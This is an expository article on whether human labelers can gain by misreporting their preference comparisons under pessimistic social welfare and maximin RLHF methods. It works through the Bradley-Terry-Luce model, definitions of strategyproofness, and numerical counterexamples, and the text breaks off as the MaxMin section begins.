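# Can labelers manipulate maximin and pessimistic social welfare RLHF?

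## How labelers' comparisons become a policy, and what counts as manipulation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a large language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. These people, called labelers, compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a numerical score, called the reward, to their choices, and further training shifts the system toward outputs with a high reward. The result is a policy, which is a possibly random rule for choosing an output for each input.

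RLHF usually fits one reward to all the labelers' answers. But labelers disagree, and two papers propose fitting a separate reward for each labeler or group, then combining the rewards by an explicit rule. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximizing the utility of the worst-off group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes pessimistic social welfare, which maximizes a cautious estimate of the labelers' combined utility.

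A labeler who knows how the rewards will be combined can work out which answers would move the policy toward his own preferences, and those answers may not be honest. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that labelers can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly under both maximin and pessimistic social welfare RLHF.

### From comparisons to a policy

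Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline in three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a language model that has already learned to predict text learns to imitate good example answers that people wrote. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

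The second stage exploits this. One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to several language models. A participant asked if the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that reply. A record like this holds a prompt, two answers and a single bit showing which one the participant preferred. An algorithm fits a reward model to many such records. The reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.

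In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to give answers that earn a high reward. The training objective is usually the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model of the first stage. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Without the penalty, the policy may produce answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Kleine Buening and colleagues omit the penalty from their analysis of MaxMin-RLHF to simplify the notation, so the policy in their examples maximizes only the objective built from the fitted rewards.

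### Why some methods keep the rewards apart

A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons in effect averages their preferences, though nobody chose that rule. Suppose 80% of the answers come from people who pick output X over output Y nine times in ten, and 20% from people who pick X one time in ten. The pooled data show X winning 74% of the time. A reward fitted to that figure represents a mild preference for X that neither group holds. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses social choice, the theory of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, to explain that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who answered, how often, and which loss function the engineers picked.

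Chakraborty and colleagues split simulated feedback on film reviews between a majority that wanted positive sentiment and cared little about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and cared little about sentiment. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness. The researchers also proved a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward parameter and any one group's. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

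Zhong and colleagues give a smaller example in which pooling destroys information. Half of a population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to the outputs A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair splits evenly in the pooled comparisons, so no reward fitted to them can identify B as the compromise. Keeping the two halves separate shows that B gives everyone 1/2. The average reward is still 1/2 for all three outputs, so a rule based only on the average does not favor any of them, while a rule based on the worst-off half's reward selects B.

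The two methods differ in how they match comparisons to the people or groups who made them. Zhong and colleagues assume that the data identifies the party behind each comparison, which may be one person or a stakeholder group. MaxMin-RLHF starts from data without group labels and infers the groups statistically. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider the simplest case, with one reward function per labeler.

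In a pooled fit, a labeler's answers are a small part of the data. If he has a reward of his own, his answers alone can determine it, and the rule then treats that reward the same as anyone else's. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work by Siththaranjan and others, who found that standard RLHF, which pools labelers' answers, in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats on each ballot. The earlier work also found that this can give labelers a reason to misreport.

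### The formal model

The theory of manipulation rests on a simplified picture of RLHF that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out for a single reward. They treat the problem as a contextual bandit, a one-step choice problem. A state s arrives at random from a fixed distribution, the system takes one action a, a reward follows, and nothing carries over to the next round. For a language model the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. (Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results to problems with several steps, but the one-step case already contains the manipulation.)

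Each pair of state and action has a feature vector φ(s, a), a list of d numbers that describe the response in its context. The reward of labeler i is linear in the features:

r(s, a) = ⟨θᵢ, φ(s, a)⟩

Here θᵢ is the labeler's reward parameter, a vector with one weight per feature, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies each weight by its feature and adds the results. The length (Euclidean norm) of θᵢ is at most B, and the length of φ(s, a) is at most L. Every reward therefore lies between −BL and BL, and the rewards of any two outputs differ by at most 2BL.

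In practice, one removes the last layer of a pretrained language model and uses that layer's inputs as φ. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The features are therefore not qualities a person could identify, such as "politeness". The theory also holds φ fixed, whereas the developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose pipeline Zhu and colleagues use as a template, could keep adjusting it while fitting the reward.

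For illustration, take two readable features, conciseness and politeness, and a labeler with θ = (1, 0.5), who values conciseness twice as much as politeness. A concise but blunt response, with features (1, 0), gives him a reward of 1, and a long-winded but polite one, with features (0, 1), gives him 0.5.

A labeler's utility under a policy is his expected reward, averaged over prompts and any randomness in the policy. It is always calculated with his true reward parameter, regardless of what he told the algorithm. If the policy picks each of the two responses half the time, the labeler above has a utility of 0.75. Because rewards are linear, his utility depends on the policy only through its average feature vector, which here is (0.5, 0.5).

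What remains is the link between rewards and picks. The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model supplies it with a formula that economists will recognize as a binary logit:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, b)))

Dividing through by the numerator shows that the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), a logistic function that depends only on the difference in reward, r(s, a) − r(s, b). The labeler with θ = (1, 0.5) prefers the concise, blunt response by 0.5, so he picks it 62% of the time. In this model, even an honest labeler's answers are partly random.

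An algorithm estimates θᵢ by maximum likelihood, choosing the vector θ under which the labeler's actual picks would have been most probable. With linear rewards, this is logistic regression of the pick on the differences between the two responses' features. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate and the true parameter is at most a constant times the square root of (d + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of comparisons. They measure that distance by weighting each direction according to how much the compared responses differed along it. If the two responses in every pair a labeler saw were equally polite, no number of comparisons would be enough to estimate his weight on politeness.

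### How picks carry intensity

A labeler submits a list of picks, with no numbers. Under the BTL model, the consistency of those picks indicates the strength of his preferences as well as their order, so he can exaggerate that strength through his picks.

Suppose a labeler's reward for one kind of response is exactly 1 higher than for another, and he judges 100 pairs of this kind. If he answers honestly, he picks the better response about 73 times. The algorithm estimates the reward difference by inverting the BTL formula, which means taking the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 73 to 27 give 0.99, close to the true value. If he instead picks the better response 95 times, the estimate is 2.94, about three times the true difference. If he picks it only 62 times, the estimate is 0.49, about half the true difference. He can therefore make his preference look stronger or weaker than it is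 by changing how consistently he picks the better response.

| Reward difference | Share of picks for the better response | Standard error of the fitted difference after 100 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.2 |

The middle column follows from the BTL formula, and the last from the standard approximation for the error of estimated log-odds, one over the square root of n·p·(1 − p), where p is the share of picks. The estimates are least precise for the largest differences. With a true difference of 5, there is about an even chance that 100 picks contain no contrary answer. In that case the likelihood keeps rising as the fitted difference grows, so the estimate has no finite value without the norm bound. Zhong and colleagues, for example, confine each party's estimate to vectors no longer than B, which also limits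 how far a labeler can push the estimate by exaggerating.

In this theory, "honest" labelers choose randomly in exactly the proportions that the BTL formula prescribes, which is a narrower condition than sincerity. A labeler can exaggerate without picking responses he likes less. If he picks his preferred response 95 times instead of 73, he goes against his own taste less often than an honest labeler does, and a supervisor who checks for consistency would probably think him the better worker. Even a sincere labeler will get a fitted parameter at or near the maximum length if he always picks the response he prefers, however slight the preference.

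A labeler can also misreport only some of his preferences. Suppose the labeler with θ = (1, 0.5) answers as if his parameter were (3, 0.5). His choice probabilities stay the same on pairs that differ only in politeness. But when one response is more concise by one unit and less polite by one unit, the pretended reward difference is 2.5 instead of 0.5, and he picks the concise response 92% of the time instead of 62%. The fitted parameter will overstate his weight on conciseness but have the correct weight on politeness. In general, a labeler misreports when he answers according to the BTL model with some other reward parameter θ′, which can differ from θ in length, direction, or both.

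Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, think pick frequencies are a very poor measure of how strong real people's preferences are. They compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with correct information. Both improvements would win almost 100% of comparisons, so the BTL model assigns them about the same reward difference, even though far more is at stake in the medical case. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so nobody observes a frequency.

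The linear model partly resolves the point about single comparisons, because every pair that differs in conciseness helps estimate the same weight, so the fit doesn't need repeated comparisons of one pair. The spelling example is harder to answer, and the formal model excludes it by assumption, since a single vector θ determines both how consistently a labeler chooses and how much he stands to gain.

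Whitfill and Slocum also had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 combinations of a prompt and two responses. The stated amounts were more tightly clustered around their center, with thinner tails, than the logistic curve that Whitfill and Slocum take the BTL model to imply, though the shape must depend in part on which pairs the labelers saw. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which response labelers picked. The comparison somewhat favors the first model, because it was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. Still, the gap should have been small if the picks alone had accurately conveyed the strength of labelers' preferences.

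This makes honest feedback less reliable, but it does little to reduce the risk of manipulation. The fitting procedure treats a labeler's consistency as strength of preference, whether or not consistency has any psychological meaning. A labeler who understands the formula can use it to express any strength of preference up to the limit, while one who doesn't will express a strength that reflects his temperament and attention as much as his values.

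### Strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn the question "can a labeler gain by lying?" into a definition. Each labeler receives a fixed batch of n pairs to compare and cannot choose or alter them. If he is truthful, his picks follow the BTL model with his true parameter θ. Call the resulting data D. If he misreports, his picks follow the BTL model with some other parameter θ′, and the data are D′. Let R stand for the data from all the other labelers, π(D, R) for the policy that the method computes, and J for the labeler's utility under his true parameter. The method is strategyproof if, for every labeler, every θ′ and every R,

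E[J(π(D, R))] ≥ E[J(π(D′, R))]

where E is the expected value over the randomness in the labeler's picks. In the language of game theory, truth-telling is a weakly dominant strategy. A labeler who knew exactly what everyone else had reported could still do no better than to be truthful, and this holds even if the others are lying. The inequality leaves room for ties, so a method that ignored its labelers altogether would count as strategyproof.

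The relaxed version subtracts a small number ε from the right-hand side. A method is ε-strategyproof if misreporting can raise a labeler's expected utility by at most ε. Suppose truthful answers give a labeler a utility of 0.50 and his best lie, in the situation most favorable to lying, gives him 0.52. If no other labeler can gain more than that in any situation, the method is 0.02-strategyproof. ε is measured in units of reward, and under the BTL model a reward difference of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement. Whether a given ε is small depends on how much the labeler's utility varies across policies. A gain of 0.02 is trivial if his utility could range from −10 to 10 and considerable if it could range only from 0.48 to 0.53.

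Under this definition, the labeler settles on θ′ before any picks exist, and chance then determines the picks. Kleine Buening and colleagues decided against letting him look at his honest picks and flip some of them, because that would blur the line between strategic manipulation and correcting noise after the fact. For example, a labeler with a true reward difference of 1 should pick the better response about 73 times in 100, but by chance he might pick it only 66 times, and the fitted difference would be 0.66. If he then flipped seven picks, he would improve his expected outcome and also make the data more faithful to his real preference. A definition that allowed flipping would count this as profitable manipulation, and almost any method that learns from noisy picks would fail the test for reasons unrelated to lying.

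This definition of manipulation covers only lies that look like the honest answers of some other person. A labeler might instead follow a pattern that matches no reward parameter, for instance by answering truthfully except on prompts about one politician. The restriction doesn't weaken a demonstration that a method can be manipulated, because one lie of the restricted kind that benefits the labeler is enough. It matters more for a guarantee of safety, because ruling out the lies the definition covers doesn't by itself rule out manipulation through other patterns.

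The definition assumes that the labeler cares about the final policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Hao and Duan, in which labelers try to influence the estimated reward. A lie may badly distort the estimated reward without changing the policy, in which case a labeler who cares about the policy has no motive to tell it.

### Strategic labelers and saboteurs

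A strategic labeler wants a policy that serves him better. He will answer honestly if that already gets him the policy he likes best, and any harm to others is a side effect. He differs from an adversary in the usual computer security sense, who wants the system to fail or to misbehave in some way that he chooses, and who will corrupt data whether or not the resulting policy would suit him as a user.

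Saboteurs and strategic labelers call for different mathematics. Researchers who study training that is robust to corrupted labels typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the comparisons, and ask how much damage that fraction can do. The natural tool for strategic labelers is mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which people with private information have no reason to misstate it. There, a single labeler may misreport every answer he gives, but is assumed to do so only when it serves his own interest. Neither approach covers the other's case. For example, a saboteur can still do serious damage to a strategyproof method, because he does not mind a policy that is worse for himself.

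Real labelers may belong to neither type. Rawat lists inattention alongside strategy and ideological motivation, and adds that the platform's contracting process selects who gets to answer. An inattentive labeler who clicks at random on a third of his pairs understates all his preferences. His picks follow the same pattern as those of someone who understates them on purpose, so the picks alone don't reveal a motive. This hardly matters for the analysis of incentives, where the question is whether a labeler can gain by misreporting. Zhong and colleagues say that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback and that they leave incentives to other work.

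### Measuring the harm to everyone else

A labeler can gain by lying without making the outcome bad, so judging the outcome requires a standard for the policy as a whole. Kleine Buening and colleagues use social welfare, the average of the labelers' true utilities, and assume that the labelers are representative of the people the system should serve. They compare the learned policy with the best available one in two ways. Suboptimality is the best policy's welfare minus the learned policy's welfare. The approximation ratio is the learned policy's welfare divided by the best policy's welfare.

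Here is an invented case with one prompt, two possible responses and three labelers.

| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of labeler 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Utility of labeler 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of labeler 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Social welfare (average) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The policy that maximizes social welfare always gives response X. Suppose labeler 3 finds a misreport that makes the method choose Y. He gains 0.4, while the other two lose 0.7 and 0.6. The learned policy has a suboptimality of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and an approximation ratio of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If his misreport had only made the method mix the two responses equally, welfare would be 0.45, with a suboptimality of 0.15 and a ratio of 0.75.

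Suboptimality depends on whether welfare averages or adds the labelers' rewards. Here it is 0.3 with averages and 0.9 with sums, so a bound on suboptimality means little unless the convention is stated. The ratio is the same under both conventions, but it changes if a constant is added to every reward. Adding 1 to every number in the table changes no labeler's preferences and no BTL probability, since comparisons fix only differences in reward. Suboptimality is still 0.3, but the ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81. A ratio is therefore informative only relative to a stated zero point, and it makes no sense unless the best policy has positive welfare.

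MaxMin-RLHF aims to maximize the utility of the worst-off labeler rather than social welfare. In the table, the lowest utility any labeler gets is 0.1 from X and 0.2 from Y. If these were the only two responses, a maximin rule would choose Y on honest reports and lose half of the attainable average welfare. A low approximation ratio under this method is therefore not evidence of manipulation. Strategyproofness compares a labeler's utility from telling the truth with their utility from lying, whatever the method's objective, so the same definition applies to both methods.

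## Pessimistic social welfare and the gain from exaggeration

Pessimistic social welfare, in its basic form, adds up the labelers' fitted rewards, so a labeler who inflates his own reward counts for more in the sum. Zhong, Deng and colleagues introduced the method in March 2024 in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, which they later revised heavily and retitled *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. The manipulation result by Kleine Buening and colleagues addresses the original version. The revision cites that result, but the method is still open to the same manipulation.

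### How the method works

The algorithm starts from comparisons sorted by party. There are M parties, and each supplies n comparisons. (If some supply more than others, the revised guarantees hold with the smallest number in place of n.)

The next step is to estimate M reward parameters. Fitting each one separately would mean learning all d weights from only n picks. Zhong and colleagues get around this by assuming that people's tastes differ along only a few dimensions. They write each parameter as

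θₘ = U αₘ

where U is a matrix with d rows and r columns, the same for everyone, and αₘ is a list of r numbers for party m. Each column of U is a combination of features that people may care about, and αₘ holds party m's weight on each combination. The algorithm chooses U and all the αₘ together, to make everyone's picks as probable as possible. If d is 4,096 and r is 10, a party's own comparisons have to settle 10 numbers instead of 4,096, and all the parties' comparisons help to find U.

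The third step puts a margin of error around each estimate. For party m, let x be the difference between the features of the two outputs in a comparison, and let Σₘ be the average of x xᵀ over that party's comparisons. Σₘ records how much the compared outputs differed in each direction. In the original paper, the confidence set Cₘ contains every θ of length at most B that satisfies

‖θ − θ̂ₘ‖ ≤ Γ, with distance measured by Σₘ

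where θ̂ₘ is the estimate. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the compared outputs differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed. Its radius Γ is a constant times the square root of

r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ))/(Mn)

The first term reflects what must be estimated from party m's own choices. The second mostly reflects the error in estimating the shared U. With probability at least 1 − δ, every party's true parameter lies in its set. This guarantee assumes the BTL model, a shared U, comparisons that vary in every direction, and parties diverse enough to reveal all r dimensions.

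Finally, the algorithm scores each policy by its welfare under the least favorable parameters in the confidence sets, and picks the policy with the best score:

maximize over π: min over θₘ in Cₘ of (1/M) Σₘ E[⟨θₘ, φ(s, π(s))⟩]

The method uses pessimism because the data are fixed in advance. Among many candidate policies, some will look good only because the comparisons contain little information about them and their estimated values happen to be too high. Scoring each policy by its worst case lowers the scores of those policies. This lets Zhong and colleagues bound the suboptimality of the learned policy by a constant times Γ times a coverage coefficient, which measures how well each party's comparisons determine the value of the best policy. The comparisons don't need to cover other policies well, because the method tends to avoid policies with poor coverage.

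The revision includes a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine outputs. Each party supplied at least n comparisons, with n ranging from 150 to 3,000. A Nash version of the method, which multiplies the parties' utilities instead of adding them, came closer to the best policy than separate fits did at every sample size. Two baselines that pooled all parties into one reward remained far from the best policy even with plenty of data. All the simulated parties answered according to their true rewards, so the experiment tests the method's statistical performance but not the parties' incentives to misreport.

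### The three versions

Zhong and colleagues treat adding rewards, multiplying them, and taking their minimum as members of one family of welfare functions. The original and the revision define these three functions differently. Below, Rₘ is party m's reward.

| Version | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | E[Σₘ Rₘ] | (1/M) Σₘ E[Rₘ] |
| Nash | E[Πₘ (Rₘ − Rₘ⁰)] | Product of the parties' expected rewards, after adding a constant C₀ to each reward |
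| Egalitarian | E[minₘ (Rₘ − Rₘ⁰)] | minₘ E[Rₘ] |

The two utilitarian formulas select the same policy. In the original Nash and egalitarian versions, Rₘ⁰ is the reward of the output that party m likes least for the given prompt, so each party's utility is measured from its own worst case. The data must then cover each party's worst output as well as the best policy. The revision drops these reference points and instead adds the same constant C₀, larger than BL, to every reward, which keeps all rewards positive. The revised egalitarian version has the same aim as MaxMin-RLHF, where a party gains by pretending to be badly off.

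Zhong and colleagues also note that, within the family, only the utilitarian rule is unaffected by adding a constant to one party's utility, and only the Nash rule is unaffected by multiplying one party's utility by a positive number. Nobody gains by faking a change that doesn't affect the rule. This gives the utilitarian rule little protection here, because a labeler can't fake a constant through comparisons anyway, but he can fake the scale of his reward, which does affect the utilitarian rule.

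### A profitable lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a small example to prove that the utilitarian version is not strategyproof. It has two labelers and two possible outputs, a and b, whose features don't depend on the prompt. We again call the features conciseness and politeness. Labeler 1 has the reward parameter (1, 0) and cares only about conciseness, while Labeler 2 has (0, 1) and cares only about politeness. Output a has features (1/2, 1/2), and output b has (3/4, 0).

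| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True utility of labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average, both honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward of labeler 1 if he reports (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after that report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the method chooses a. If labeler 1 instead answers as if his parameter were (1, −1), pretending to dislike politeness when he is indifferent to it, his apparent reward for a drops to zero and the method chooses b. His true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0. Average welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.375, an approximation ratio of 0.75.

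The proof assumes the algorithm has enough data, with good enough coverage, to estimate both reported parameters perfectly. The confidence sets then shrink to points, so pessimism has no effect. The example does not show how often labelers would be in such a position.

It is easy to work out which lies succeed. If labeler 1 reports (x, y), his apparent reward is (x + y)/2 for a and 3x/4 for b. Labeler 2 adds 1/2 to the total for a and nothing to the total for b. So b wins when

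3x/4 > (x + y)/2 + 1/2

which simplifies to

x − 2y > 2

Labeler 1's true parameter, (1, 0), gives 1, which is too low for b to win, but the lie (1, −1) gives 3, which is more than enough. The successful report closest to the truth lies just beyond (1.2, −0.4), so he could make b win by modestly overstating his taste for conciseness and pretending to dislike politeness slightly. He could also exaggerate only his taste for conciseness by reporting (2.5, 0). This multiplies his true parameter by 2.5, which preserves his ranking of every possible pair of outputs and still makes b win.

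The two kinds of lie give different vectors but have the same effect on the choice. Labeler 1 truly prefers b to a by 0.25, and labeler 2 prefers a to b by 0.5. The utilitarian rule compares these margins, so labeler 1 needs his to appear larger than 0.5 to get b chosen. The BTL formula converts each margin into the rate at which the labeler picks b over a.

| Labeler 1's report | Apparent lead of b over a | How often he picks b over a | Method's choice |
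|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 0.25 | 56% | a |
| (2.5, 0) | 0.625 | 65% | b |
| (1, −1) | 0.75 | 68% | b |

The threshold is a rate of 62%. On this pair, then, labeler 1 wins by picking the output he really does prefer about six more times in every hundred than the BTL model expects of him. (On other pairs, the lie (1, −1) can require him to pick against his taste. The lie (2.5, 0) never does.)

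With only two outputs, overshooting does a labeler no harm, so every labeler may as well exaggerate as far as the method allows. Each can report a lead of at most B times the distance between the two feature vectors. If they all report this maximum, their leads are the same size and the method reduces to a majority vote. Suppose one labeler prefers b by 0.5 and two others prefer a by 0.1 each. Honest reports would select b, which has the higher welfare. If all three exaggerate to the limit, a wins two to one, because the reports no longer contain the information about intensity that the separate reward models were meant to preserve.

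### Forcing reports to the same length

Rescaling every fitted parameter to length 1 keeps labelers from gaining by reporting a longer vector, but they can still manipulate the example by changing the vector's direction. The lie (2.5, 0) no longer works, because it rescales back to (1, 0). Every unit vector strictly between (0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1) still gives a value of x − 2y above the threshold of 2. The largest value is 2.236, at (0.447, −0.894). The original lie, (1, −1), also still works, because it rescales to (0.707, −0.707), which gives 2.12.

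The loophole exists because length measures a labeler's total weight across all features, while his influence on a choice depends on how his weights align with the difference between the outputs. If labeler 1 is honest, he puts all his allowed weight on conciseness. But a and b differ by 0.5 in politeness and only 0.25 in conciseness, so he can exaggerate his preference between them by moving weight to politeness, without increasing the length.

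A common length limits what labeler 1 can achieve against a larger opposition. If a third labeler with the same tastes as labeler 2 joins, the condition becomes x − 2y > 4, which no vector shorter than about 1.79 can satisfy. But the limit depends on the net lead of the other labelers, which can stay small even in a large group. If a thousand more labelers join and their leads between a and b cancel out, labeler 1 faces the same condition as before.

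Normalization can also lead to a worse choice when everyone is honest. Suppose labeler 2 hardly cares about politeness and has the parameter (0, 0.1). Average welfare is then 0.275 for a and 0.375 for b, so b is the better choice. Rescaling turns his parameter into (0, 1), and the method chooses a. Ignoring the parameter's length prevents false claims of intensity from misleading the method, but it also discards accurate information about how much labelers care.

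### Why pessimism doesn't catch the lie

Pessimism means acting on the worst plausible reading of the data, but it only allows for uncertainty about which parameter produced a labeler's answers, not about whether he answered honestly. If labeler 1 answers as if his parameter were (1, −1), his picks follow the same distribution as those of an honest labeler who dislikes politeness. The confidence set therefore forms around (1, −1) and shrinks toward that false parameter as data accumulate.

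The algebra makes the point more precisely. Let z be the average feature vector of a policy. If each labeler has a separate confidence ellipsoid, and the length limit B doesn't cut into it, then the lowest reward that labeler m's ellipsoid allows for the policy is

⟨θ̂ₘ, z⟩ − Γ √(zᵀ Σₘ⁻¹ z)

The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is the penalty for uncertainty, which depends on the policy (through z) and on which outputs the labeler compared (through Σₘ), but not on his answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise observe that a labeler can't influence the coverage coefficient in their method, because it depends only on the outputs he was shown.

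Pessimism has little effect in the example. If both labelers have equally good coverage in both directions (Σₘ is the identity matrix) and Γ is 0.2, their penalties add up to 0.28 for a and 0.30 for b. After the lie (1, −1), the total reward over both labelers is 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22 for a and 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 for b. The method still chooses b because pessimism lowers both outputs' rewards by almost the same amount.

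Pessimism can hinder a lie that favors a policy the data cover badly. Suppose the outputs the labelers compared rarely differed in conciseness, so that the corresponding entry of Σₘ is 0.04 instead of 1. Output b gets all its value from conciseness, so its total penalty rises to 1.5, against 1.02 for a. The lie (1, −1) now fails, with a at −0.52 and b at −0.75. The condition for success becomes x − 2y > 3.92, which labeler 1 can meet by exaggerating more and reporting (1, −1.5). Poor coverage therefore forces him to tell a bigger lie, but stops him only if the required report exceeds the length limit.

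Even when this protection works, it doesn't distinguish honest labelers from dishonest ones, because a labeler who truly had the parameter (1, −1) would submit the same data and meet the same obstacle. The protection also fades as the number of comparisons grows, because Γ shrinks. This makes the method more accurate when labelers are honest, but also more responsive to those who exaggerate.

The theorem of Zhong and colleagues still holds when a labeler lies in this way, provided his pretended parameter also satisfies their assumptions. But the policy it guarantees is nearly optimal for a population in which his pretended parameter replaces his true one.

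### What shared estimation adds

The penalty formula treats each labeler's estimate as depending only on his own answers. In the full method, the estimates depend on one another through U, so one labeler's lie might also change the estimates for the others. The counterexample doesn't show this effect, because it assumes perfect estimates and because its two labelers' honest preferences already need two dimensions, so a shared representation can't compress them.

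In a different example, five labelers all have true parameters (1, 0), and the algorithm assumes, correctly, that one dimension is enough (r = 1). One of them reports (1, −1). No single direction fits both that report and the other four, so the algorithm compromises. For simplicity, we assume equal coverage in both directions and replace the logistic likelihood with squared error. The best-fitting direction is then (0.973, −0.230), which gives the following estimates.

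| | Reported parameter | Estimate with separate fits | Estimate with the shared fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four honest labelers | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.95, −0.22) |
| The misreporting labeler | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.17, −0.28) |
| Sum of all five | (5, −1) | (5, −1) | (4.96, −1.17) |

The honest labelers now appear to dislike the second feature, although none of their answers indicated this. The damage to the utilitarian rule is modest because the rule uses only the sum, in which the weight on the second feature goes from −1 to −1.17. With a hundred honest labelers instead of four, that weight would go from −1 to about −1.01, and the error would be spread across so many people that each person's estimate would be off by only 0.01.

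The Nash and egalitarian versions treat labelers individually, so the shared fit could either weaken or strengthen the misreporting labeler's influence. It absorbs most of his false dislike, which weakens him, but it also attributes some of that dislike to people who could otherwise have offset it.

The confidence sets can't be relied on to cover this error, because their radius comes from a theorem that assumes every parameter fits the shared representation, and the lie violates that assumption. More data will shrink the sets, but the estimates for the four honest labelers will stay at about −0.22 on the second feature, so their true parameters will eventually fall outside them. If the algorithm allowed two dimensions, it could fit all five reports exactly and the problem would disappear. The risk therefore depends on how small an r the developers choose. A lie that stays within the dimensions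 people really differ on doesn't affect the other labelers' estimates once there is enough data.

### The Nash version on the same instance

If welfare is the product of the labelers' utilities, a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating the scale of his reward, at least if utility is measured from a fixed zero. Multiplying labeler 1's reward by 2.5 multiplies the welfare of every policy by 2.5 and does not change their ranking, so the lie (2.5, 0) achieves nothing. The lie (1, −1) changes the direction of his parameter and needs a separate check.

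Return to outputs a and b, and let the policy choose b with probability p. (Both versions of the paper use deterministic policies for this method, but the random case is informative.) With honest reports and a reference point of zero, the Nash product is

(0.5 + 0.25p) × 0.5(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0, so the policy always chooses a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), his apparent utility becomes 0.75p and the product becomes 0.75p × 0.5(1 − p). That is largest at p = 1/2. His true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.625, half the gain that the same lie brings under the utilitarian rule, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

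He can do even better by reporting (0.1, −1), which claims a reward of −0.45 for a and 0.075 for b. If the rule must keep every labeler's apparent utility above zero, it has to choose b at least 86% of the time to keep his above zero. The product is largest halfway between 86% and 100%, at about 93%, which gives him a true utility of 0.73. Because the zero is fixed, he can in effect veto any policy that chooses a too often, and the worse he claims a is, the more often the rule must choose b.

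The original paper's reference point removes the veto by recalculating each labeler's zero from his own fitted reward. Labeler 1's worst output is a, so his utility counts from 0.5, and labeler 2's worst output is b, so his counts from 0. With honest reports the product is 0.25p × 0.5(1 − p), which is already largest at p = 1/2. Reporting (1, −1) changes nothing, and no other report helps either, because with two outputs, counting from the worst one and ignoring scale means that only each labeler's preferred output matters.

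That immunity disappears if we add a third output c with features (0, 0), such as an empty reply. Output c gives both labelers a reward of zero, so under honest reports both reference points are zero and the policy always chooses a. After the lie (1, −1), labeler 1's lowest apparent reward is still zero, and the policy again splits evenly between a and b, so he gains 0.125. He can't push the probability of b above one half, since his apparent utility can no longer go negative. The lie is even less effective with deterministic policies, which the original paper uses. Every output then gives at least one labeler his lowest apparent reward, so all three products are zero and the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

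The revision's constant C₀ removes most of this protection. With deterministic policies, the method compares a product of (C₀ + 0.5)² for a with (C₀ + 0.75) × C₀ for b when both labelers are honest, and a wins. If labeler 1 reports (x, y), b wins when

x − 2y − 2 > (x + y)/C₀

For the lie (1, −1), the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the lie succeeds for any value of the constant. With C₀ = 2, for example, honest reports give 6.25 for a and 5.5 for b, and the lie lowers a's value to 5. Labeler 1 then always gets b and receives the full utility of 0.75, as he does under the utilitarian rule.

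As C₀ grows, the right side of the condition shrinks toward zero, leaving the utilitarian condition, x − 2y > 2. This happens because a large constant makes everyone's utility proportionally similar, and a product of nearly equal numbers behaves much like a sum. The constant also makes pure exaggeration possible again, because scaling up θ no longer scales the whole reward. If the length limit B is 4, the longest feature vector has length 0.75 and C₀ is 3.5, labeler 1 can report (4, 0), which is four times his true parameter, and the revised Nash rule will choose b.

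## MaxMin-RLHF and the gain from appearing worst off

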